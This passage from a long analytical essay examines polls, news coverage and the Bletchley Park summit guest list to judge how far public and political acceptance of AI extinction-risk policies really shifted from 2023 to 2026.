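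In the same survey, YouGov (2023) told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine per cent supported it (41 per cent strongly and 28 per cent somewhat), and 13 per cent opposed it.

People had read those words about profound risks just before the extinction question, which might have made their answers more anxious. YouGov checked this with a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April, and the result was again 46 per cent. In the second poll, YouGov put the extinction question before the one about the pause, let respondents first say that extinction by AI was impossible (10 per cent did), and listed AI as one of nine possible causes.

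The second poll also tested the wording of the pause question by giving each respondent one of three versions at random.

| Version of the question, April 2023 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments from either side | 57% | 22% |
| The original, with the technology leaders' fears | 61% | 19% |
| The original, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

Strategists usually gave this range as 58 to 61 per cent. About 330 people answered each version, so the margin of error is at least 5 points and the three results are statistically indistinguishable.

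The original wording produced 69 per cent support in the first poll and 61 in the second, so wording cannot explain the drop. The order of the questions had changed, and the second sample included only citizens. YouGov also pointed out that it had conducted the first poll shortly after the letter came out. If the timing explains the drop, some of the support disappeared within about a week, which would be unusual for a settled opinion.

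Other results in the second poll suggest that people readily express concern about extinction. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about world war. A pandemic worried 53 per cent, climate change 52 per cent, and an alien invasion 25 per cent. Before the survey named any cause, only 43 per cent were concerned about the human race ending. Slightly more were later concerned about AI ending it, although anyone who fears extinction by AI must also fear extinction. Mentioning a specific cause seems to create some of the concern that pollsters measure.

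YouGov and Monmouth also found opposite relationships between age and concern. At Monmouth, concern rose with age, from 46 per cent of people under 35 to 61 per cent of those aged 55 and over. At YouGov, ten weeks later, it fell with age, from 60 per cent of people under 30 to 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. One poll was by telephone and the other online, and the questions differed slightly, but neither difference obviously explains the reversal, so the polls do not establish which age groups were more worried.

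### Rethink Priorities asks again

Later in April, Rethink Priorities, where Guest worked, repeated several of these questions with 2,444 American adults from an online survey pool and adjusted the results to match the population. For the pause question, it told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and included the view of others who disagreed. Fifty-one per cent supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed it and 20 per cent were neutral.

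The researchers thought "concerned" was ambiguous, since someone who is very concerned about extinction may mean that she thinks it likely, that it would be terrible, or that the thought keeps her awake. They therefore separated these meanings. Nine per cent of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. In daily life, 72 per cent worried a little or not at all about any negative effects of AI. When people had to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI.

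Rethink Priorities also found that 48 per cent expected more good than harm from AI and 31 per cent expected more harm. Three months earlier, Monmouth had found that 9 per cent expected more good and 41 per cent more harm. Attitudes are very unlikely to have improved that much in the spring of the pause letter, so the difference probably came partly from the questions. Monmouth had defined AI as something like computers "being able to think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind, and it offered fewer answers to choose from.

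The researchers warned that some of the answers might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when asked. They concluded that Americans would probably welcome well-designed regulation, but that more extreme positions might have little mass appeal.

### The poll Elmore cited

The highest figures came from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that Daniel Colson founded in 2023 to campaign for policies against catastrophic risk. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for the institute between 18 and 21 July, and the institute published the results in August. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reported that 76 per cent believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and that 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate it. The institute's polling also found that 82 per cent wanted to "go slowly and deliberately". These were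 the main figures Elmore used in September to argue that the public was ready for a campaign.

The 76 per cent who believed that AI could eventually threaten humanity is consistent with YouGov's 46 per cent who were concerned that it would end humanity. People can believe the first without being concerned about the second, just as most people accept that an asteroid could hit the Earth without worrying that one will. The 82 per cent for going slowly is harder to interpret, because the alternative was to speed development up. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) collected other questions about pace, including one by the polling firm Public First that offered a middle option.

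| What respondents considered in 2023 | For slowing or pausing | Against |
|---|---|---|
| "Go slowly and deliberately" or speed up, after brief arguments (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 8% |
| Slow AI down or develop it more quickly (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 12% |
| Whether stopping or significantly slowing AI would be good (AI Policy Institute) | 62% | 26% |
| Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development (YouGov) | 58% | 23% |
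| Pause on AI research, after arguments from both sides (Rethink Priorities) | 51% | 25% |
| "Legally enforced pause" on advanced research (AI Policy Institute) | 49% | 25% |
| Slow down, keep the present pace or accelerate (Public First) | 33% | 11% for accelerating, 39% for the present pace |

Support falls as the question comes closer to describing a law. Just under half of respondents supported a legally enforced pause, which is a policy in Overton's sense, while going slowly is only an attitude. Support also falls when a poll offers a middle option. When Public First let people choose the present pace, more of them chose that than slowing down. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents on all three questions about a pause, so a politician who backed one in 2023 would have had more voters agreeing with her than disagreeing. The senators who dismissed the idea seemed to assume less support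 than that.

### Agreement, silence and sponsors

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias, and it inflates agreement when a question offers a single statement to accept or reject. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of this type, reported by Business Insider, 61 per cent agreed that AI threatened humanity, nearly three times as many as disagreed. The AI Policy Institute found 70 per cent agreement with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. It is awkward to tell a pollster that preventing human extinction should not be a priority, so agreement would probably have been high whatever people thought of AI.

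None of these pollsters measured how large the bias towards agreeing was. They could have given half the sample the opposite statement, for example that AI poses no threat to humanity, and counted how many agreed with that too. Questions that make people choose between rival answers avoid the problem. Far fewer people chose AI on those questions, as with the 4 per cent in Rethink Priorities' poll.

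Results also depend on how easily people can decline to answer. Three polls in 2023 asked about a federal agency to regulate AI, and two of them, by Monmouth and Rethink Priorities, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. The AI Policy Institute's figures come from The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

| Poll on a federal AI agency | For | Against | Unsure |
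|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January, by telephone | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| Rethink Priorities, April, online | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, July, online | 56% | 14% | 30% |

Monmouth and the AI Policy Institute found almost identical support for an agency, but Monmouth found nearly three times as much opposition. Its interviewers recorded "don't know" only when someone volunteered it, so people without a view were pushed to pick a side, and many evidently picked "oppose". With less opposition in its own poll, the AI Policy Institute could announce that voters wanted an agency by more than three to one, and Republicans by two to one. In Monmouth's poll only 36 per cent of Republicans were in favour, which would have led a Republican senator to the opposite conclusion.

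A similar effect may explain an outlier among the polls on the six-month pause. AI Impacts lists a YouGov poll in which 80 per cent supported the pause and 19 per cent opposed it, leaving almost nobody undecided. In another YouGov poll on the list, support was 56 per cent and 24 per cent gave no opinion. The most likely reason for the difference is that the outlier had no "not sure" option.

The AI Policy Institute's influence as sponsor is easier to see in what it publicised than in the answers. It said openly that it wanted to use polling to press lawmakers to act, and its August announcement led with the large majorities rather than the 49 per cent who supported a legally enforced pause. But YouGov did the fieldwork, and the institute's 56 per cent for an agency was only one point above Monmouth's figure. A later Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach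 to AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News had no campaign to promote, and its question included a strong argument for speed, so the institute's 82 per cent was not just a product of its sponsorship.

### What happens when the answer has a price

Respondents can support a pause without giving anything up. A Politico poll about data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, gives some idea of how a price changes answers. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 per cent would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell by more than a third, to 23 per cent, if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it added $50.

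That poll attached a cost to supporting AI infrastructure, so it did not directly measure opinion about restrictions on AI. But a pause would also have drawbacks, such as delayed medicines, lower returns on pensions invested in technology companies, or an advantage for China, and the pollsters of 2023 did not ask people to weigh them. YouGov came closest with its balanced wording, which quoted critics who warned of lost economic and social benefits, and support hardly changed. Those benefits were vague, though, and YouGov did not ask anyone to imagine paying a particular sum.

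Even sincere support may never affect an election, because a voter has many opinions but only one vote for each office. If she wants AI regulated but chooses her senator for his position on taxes, he can ignore her view of AI without losing her vote. He has to consider how many people would change their vote over AI, which depends on the issue's salience.

### Opinion without salience

Each month the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. In September 2023, after six months of hearings, letters and warnings, AI Impacts cited Gallup's figures to report that AI was the most important political issue for less than 1 per cent of people. The AI Policy Institute conceded when announcing its own poll that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics", because its effects so far had been moderate.

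AI in 2023 differs most from crime in the late 1960s in public salience. Press coverage and hearings increased in both cases, but the share of poll respondents who named the issue as the most important problem rose for crime and stayed near zero for AI.

Three years later, people still rarely named AI as the most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) classifies such answers under "Advancement of computers/technology". From November 2025 to July 2026, that category reached 1 per cent only in December and April, and it never exceeded 1 per cent through September. Respondents could name several problems, so an answer counted even if AI was not named first. The category may miss some concern about AI, since someone who fears losing her job to a machine might answer "unemployment".

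People outside the United States also gave AI a low priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They add that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine the policy.

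Because AI was a low-salience issue, a politician who proposed to license AI companies in 2023 had little to fear from voters, most of whom agreed or had no opinion. In that sense the policy was inside the Overton window. But low salience also meant she could expect to gain few votes, so opposition from an AI company or her own party's leaders could easily outweigh the benefit.

### Can warnings about extinction change minds?

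Strategists hoped that more warnings would raise both concern and salience. Two studies tested what happens when people read such warnings.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

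Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The experiments do not show whether the change lasts beyond the survey.

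The study's main purpose was to test whether talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, as Lazar and his co-authors feared in 2023. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correction. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that no consistent evidence of distraction exists. That is reassuring about readers, but Lazar and his co-authors were also worried about governments, which have limited time for legislation and which the experiments did not study.

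In every group, including people who had just read about extinction, participants rated immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses as more likely than existential ones. They thought the two kinds of harm would matter about equally if they happened.

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, doing this 15 times. Forcing a choice prevents people from rating every message highly and largely avoids agreement bias.

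Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly. Existential risk came last overall and was the weakest or second-weakest theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method only ranks messages against one another, so an extinction message could persuade many people and still come last if the others persuaded more. Three messages are also a small sample of what campaigners could say about extinction, and a single sentence can lower a theme's score. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one odd sentence about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Respondents also said what would move them to act but did not have to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom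 thought of unemployment caused by AI as a political matter, and often felt that retraining was their own responsibility.

The authors work for campaigning and policy organisations and recommend building a movement around jobs and children, so the result suits their strategy. But they share the extinction campaigners' concern about catastrophic risk and had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. Their finding also fits Hoes and Gilardi's ratings and Rethink Priorities' 72 per cent figure.

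### From 2023 to late 2026

Pollsters rarely repeated their questions, so it is hard to tell whether Americans became more worried about AI after 2023. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. The most useful exception is YouGov's question about extinction, which it asked more than once.

| Date | Sample of US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
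|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The second figure, from YouGov (2023), dates from less than three weeks after the British summit, so even that event did not raise concern above its April level. The third comes from YouGov research that MarketingProfs summarised. Concern fell ten points in twenty months, more than sampling error would normally produce. This looks like the decline that Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts, but YouGov reported in 2025 that concern about extinction had risen again since March of that year.

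Britain has a longer series of polls. YouGov (2023) had spent six years tracking what people saw as the top threats to human survival when the share naming AI suddenly rose by ten points in 2023. Together with Monmouth's comparison with 2015, this rise is the best polling evidence that concern about extinction was higher in 2023 than before.

These polls also bear on whether using AI makes people more or less afraid of it, a question on which Ó hÉigeartaigh's readers disagreed. In April 2023, 63 per cent of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. In late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, which was above average. By contrast, Monmouth found in 2015 that the heaviest users of technology in general were the least worried. The recent figures count against the theory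 that familiarity calms people, but younger people were more worried about extinction in YouGov's polling, and if they also use AI more, age may explain part of the gap.

By 2026 pollsters were asking more often about the speed of AI development, and their results were similar.

| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January, registered voters | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
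| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | Not reported | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The January figures come from Fox News, which also found that 63 per cent doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, much as in its polls since 2023. The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the May result from YouGov (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the September poll of 2,140 adults. These questions differ too much from those asked in 2023 to show whether the public had become more cautious, but a majority favoured caution at both the start and the end of the period. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did find that growing numbers expected AI to do more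 harm than good in daily life and education.

Salience was more stable than concern because it stayed close to zero. Concern was much higher throughout, but it rose and fell, at least on questions that pollsters repeated. Strategists who cited polls in 2023 were therefore right that most Americans favoured caution, but some wrongly assumed that politicians would have to act on that preference.

Some signs of change had appeared by autumn 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections. That gives AI a place in campaigns, but a large part of the objection to data centres is about electricity bills. In the Politico poll, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, ahead of job losses at 21 per cent.

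The AP-NORC poll also found that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents could rate any number of goals this highly, and about as many did so for protecting American workers, so the figure is better evidence of what people thought than of how much the issue mattered to them. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, Trump's voters had been more worried than Biden's, by 70 per cent to 60. The two polls asked questions too different for a comparison to prove that AI has become partisan in the way Elmore feared, and YouGov found a gap of only five points between the parties around the start of June 2026.

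Voters who cared about AI had no clear party to choose. Twenty-three per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

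## What did the surge in news coverage and searches measure?

Almost every strategist who argued in 2023 that the Overton window had moved cited news coverage. Americans read a great deal about AI that year, but fewer than 1 per cent told Gallup it was the country's most important problem. Heavy coverage evidently did not mean that the public considered AI a priority.

Akash's list of articles from March 2023 could not show a trend, because Akash had picked the examples and had no earlier count to compare them with. The list also didn't account for how much the newspapers published in total. Large newspapers publish so much that a page of links on AI takeover could be a rising or falling share of their output.

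*Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a University of Nottingham blog post, supplied some of the missing baseline. On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched the newspaper database Nexis for "existential risk" together with AI. She found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The numbers had started to climb around 2017.

Her examples from 2015 could also have led a reader to conclude that AI risk was becoming mainstream, seven years before ChatGPT. British papers that year reported Elon Musk's description of AI as humanity's "biggest existential threat", Stephen Hawking's warning that it could end the human race, and Nick Bostrom's claim that it was more dangerous than global warming. In December the Financial Times wrote that prominent entrepreneurs and scientists were sounding the alarm.

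### How much coverage, and of what?

The rise in coverage began with news about products. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that online news about ChatGPT only picked up in January and February 2023, around the time BuzzFeed announced that it would use the chatbot to create content and Microsoft built a similar one into its search engine, Bing. The pause letter came a month later.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025) reports a count of news articles made for the European Commission and the European Parliament. Mainstream outlets worldwide published fewer than 1,000 articles a month on generative AI throughout 2022, and about twelve times as many by June 2023. By March 2025 the volume had nearly halved, though the paper does not specify from which month. Its total of 293,729 articles up to July 2025 implies an average of at least 9,000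 a month from January 2023 onwards. AI coverage therefore stayed high for about two years after the pause letter in spring 2023, much too long to be explained by a brief panic.

The researchers' software classified less than 30 per cent of the mainstream articles as negative. Positive articles, often about investment and start-ups winning awards, were the largest group in every month. The researchers mention human extinction as a theme of "unverified" sources, which fact-checkers and EU officials had linked to false information, but their example comes from the website of The Nation, an established American political magazine.

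*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The share containing language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, a modest change from an already high level. Articles also referred more often to "AI risks" without ever explaining what the risks were. Readers already worried about extinction and readers worried about biased hiring software could both count such an article as support.

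The increase is much larger over a longer period. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles on AI risk went from 0.31 per cent of The Wall Street Journal in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with a sharp rise after 2022. These figures have both a denominator and a baseline, but the study was about share prices and defined AI risk broadly, so they cover much more than catastrophe. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which sampled news from six regions, reports that existential threats made up 9.0 per cent of AI-risk coverage in Europe. Only the Middle East gave them comparable emphasis, so at least nine-tenths of the risk coverage in every region was about something else.

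The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects media reports of harm from AI, such incidents are getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The monitor uses a very broad notion of an incident. In November 2026 its entries included South Korean pupils who cheated in exams with smart glasses, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, some of which grew as a share of coverage while others shrank or came and went.

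*Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) gives a monthly series from November 2022 to June 2026. It is based on 1.1 million online articles that mentioned both generative AI and some sign of policy or regulation, each scored for several themes. The risk theme includes existential concerns along with other harms and threats.

| Month | Risk and safety | Regulation and governance |
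|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| February 2023 | 0.32 | 2.13 |
| April 2023 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| June 2023 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| October 2023 | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| January 2024 | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| October 2024 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| October 2025 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| June 2026 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The published table gives no unit for these scores, so they are useful only for comparing months. They reflect how much articles about AI policy emphasised risk, not how many articles there were. Surprisingly, the spring of the pause letter and the extinction statement hardly stands out. Emphasis on risk peaked in October 2023, at about four times its April level, when Biden signed his executive order and Britain was about to host its summit. The summit's official name included "AI Safety", so journalists may have raised the score just by naming it. The average for the first half of 2026 was slightly below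 that for March to June 2023. The series ends before the White House accord and Burnham's warning about a tipping point.

None of these researchers counted articles about extinction month by month, so their work cannot show how high coverage of it rose in spring 2023 or how quickly it fell. Two scholars made the closest comparison, an annual one, in The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*. They collected articles containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" from three leading American newspapers between 1980 and 2023 and removed those about religion or entertainment. That left 9,380 articles that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was almost absent until 2015, and in 2023 it overtook nuclear war for the first time. The comparison shows that AI had become one of the dangers journalists describe with these words, but an article mocking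 the idea of an AI apocalypse would also count.

### Did extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics thought extinction was getting far too much of this attention. In June 2023, an editorial in the journal Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. The editorial also objected that the idea let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

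The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the historian Matthew Connelly replied in July in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). The title of Price's later version, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), sums up his principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is much worse than treating a false alarm.

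Price compared AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, he suggested a limit closer to that of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. By that standard, anyone who dismisses the danger must be extremely confident, and he did not think Nature's editors had the expertise to justify such confidence.

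He considered the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. He answered that the probabilities experts gave for an AI disaster were far from tiny. This supports hearing the experts out, but it doesn't settle how much space a newspaper should give them, since other risks deserve coverage too. Price wanted work on present and future risks to go together. Brauner and Chan argued similarly in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time that August, that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

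Whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another is an empirical question. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) was frustrated that people on both sides answered it without looking at evidence. He worked in AI governance and said his views were closer to those of people worried about extinction.

Grunewald used Google search data from 1 January 2022 onwards. A simple correlation would mislead, because when AI is in the news, people search for both extinction and algorithmic bias. He therefore assumed that general interest in AI (*A*) affects interest in existential risk (*X*) and interest in some other topic (*Y*), and that *X* may also affect *Y*. In a simple linear form, this is:

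*X* = *aA* + *u*

*Y* = *bA* + *cX* + *v*

The terms *u* and *v* stand for everything else that influences each kind of interest. He wanted to estimate *c*, which is negative if existential risk distracts people from the other topic. His estimates are reliable only if *u* and *v* are independent, and they probably are not. For example, a Senate hearing on both extinction and copyright would prompt searches for both, which the model would wrongly count as interest in one causing interest in the other. Grunewald acknowledged that the model was inaccurate and called its results weak evidence.

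He estimated *c* for 14 topics, people and organisations associated with AI's present harms. The table shows seven of these estimates, in standard deviations. The last column compares searches after existential risk gained attention with searches from ChatGPT's launch until then.

| Search topic | Effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Later change in interest |
|---|---|---|---|
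| Emily Bender, a linguist critical of AI hype | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

For ten of the 14 topics, the interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no effect. Grunewald named copyright as the one possible exception among present harms, but his interval for "AI ethics" also lies just below zero. Searches for copyright still rose, though he considered the term too broad to reveal much about AI. Even the larger effects are moderate, since an increase of 0.3 standard deviations moves a topic from the 50th to the 62nd percentile.

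He also checked whether the model linked existential risk to people known for warning about it. The estimated effect was 0.3 for Stuart Russell, only 0.1 for Yudkowsky, and slightly negative for the researcher Paul Christiano. A method that barely connects existential risk with Yudkowsky could easily miss a real distraction effect, so the results near zero are only mildly reassuring.

Grunewald found no sign of distraction in funding either. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Foundations can take months to decide on grants, as he pointed out, so a shift in their priorities might not have appeared yet.

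He also made a passing remark that matters more for the Overton window. If interest in anything had fallen since the spring, he wrote, it was interest in AI safety advocates and existential risk, "by regressing back to the mean". He did not say how far it had fallen. Searches mainly measure curiosity, and someone who has already looked up a term has less reason to do so again. YouGov's figure for concern about extinction fell only from 46 to 43 per cent between April and November, so people could stop searching for the subject and remain almost as worried about it.

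### Was it a panic?

Other critics thought the coverage exaggerated the danger and would lead to bad laws. In May 2023 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, published *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"*, which advised policymakers to "hit pause" on new rules for generative AI until the panic subsided.

A year later, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) called 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for technopanics, which it defined as intense public, political and academic responses to new media or technologies. An intense response to a real danger would also fit that definition, so the label does not by itself show that people were wrong to be alarmed.

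In Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that news outlets began competing for the most alarming headline after a New York Times reporter published his unsettling conversation with Bing's chatbot. She also cited Time's June cover, which read "The End of Humanity". These examples show that some editors expected alarming stories to sell. But she had selected them, as Akash had selected his, so they reveal little about typical coverage. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies that found the opposite problem, in which industry set the tone and critical voices were far from dominant. That agrees with the count by Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues, in which most articles were positive.

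### Who was writing in Sweden?

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a study of Swedish newspapers, records who made each argument, which the larger counts do not. The team searched an archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, read them all, and kept only the 74 that were really about AI. A simple keyword count would have been more than four times too high, which is a reason for caution about every automated count.

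Three native Swedish speakers, trained in economics, computer science and political science, divided the articles among themselves. They marked each as mainly about a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. The long-term category covered hypothetical dangers as well as existential ones.

| Main argument | Academics | Industry | Industry and academia | NGOs | Politicians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
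| Long-term risk | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Short-term risk | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 31 |
| No risk | 9 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 32 |

Opinion pieces multiplied from January 2023, but those about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and no computer scientist wrote any. With so few articles, one writer could noticeably change how the national debate appeared.

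Bruinsma and colleagues concluded that academics, not politicians, were leading the discussion. They did not test whether the articles influenced politicians or the public. For that they relied on earlier research, including a Swedish study by Shehata and Strömbäck, which found that people came to see heavily covered issues as more important over time. Sören Holmberg had found that Swedish voters followed party representatives on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s. If the same were true of AI, professors' articles would matter less to voters than politicians' silence. But politicians can act without writing for newspapers, and much of Sweden's AI policy was being made at EU level.

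### Does hostile coverage count?

When an organization attacks an idea, that is evidence it thinks the idea has influence. ITIF would have had little reason to warn against a "rush to regulate" if it had considered regulation impossible. A hostile report can therefore be better evidence about the Overton window than a friendly one, because it concerns policies and comes from people who dislike them. But opponents also have reason to exaggerate the threat of heavy regulation, since it helps them attract attention and support.

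Hostile coverage can also narrow the window. A senator who expects newspapers to call her hysterical has a reason not to propose a pause, even if they would print her proposal in full. The effect depends on what the critics want. ITIF wanted fewer new rules, whereas Nature's editors wanted action on the harms AI was already causing and feared that talk of doomsday would weaken the case for it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that people worried about present harms and those worried about losing control of AI support many of the same proposals. An editorial that ridicules fears of extinction could therefore make it easier for a politician to support compulsory audits, but harder to justify them by mentioning extinction.

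A count of articles adds all of these together. High volume shows that editors expected readers to be interested, and that a politician could raise the subject without explaining it from the beginning. It cannot show which restrictions she could safely support. To learn that, researchers would need to count how often the press reported politicians backing particular measures, and check whether it treated them as eccentric for doing so.

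## What did the invitations to the Bletchley Park summit show?

The British summit on AI safety was the closest that people worried about catastrophic risk came to an official welcome in 2023. Sunak announced it in June, shortly after the extinction statement came out. Policymakers were then "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Delegates met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the opening day, Barnett included the summit in his evidence that the Overton window had moved.

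A host can invite a guest without agreeing with them, just as editors can print an article about extinction without agreeing with it. But a host has few places, so inviting a campaigner means turning someone else away.

### Nine groups out of 120

Matt Clifford, a leading planner of the summit, expected about 100 people because the venue was small and he wanted tightly focused discussions, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

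The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and seven multilateral organisations, such as the United Nations, as confirmed guests. There were about 150 places for these 120 bodies, so most could send only one person.

Seven of the 46 academic and civil society organisations had catastrophic risk as a main concern. They were the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Beijing-based Concordia AI, and Open Philanthropy, which also funded much other work. Two more, Apollo Research and Conjecture, appear among the companies. The total of nine understates how many guests took the danger seriously, because it excludes universities such as Berkeley, where Stuart Russell works,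 and AI companies whose heads had signed the extinction statement.

The organisations behind the pause letter and the extinction statement were both on the guest list. Calling for a pause evidently did not disqualify a group, although neither Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, nor the campaign group Pause AI was on the list.

The government also invited the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work mainly on AI's present harms. Meta sent Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic of the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The government cannot have agreed with all of them, so an invitation showed only that it thought a group worth hearing.

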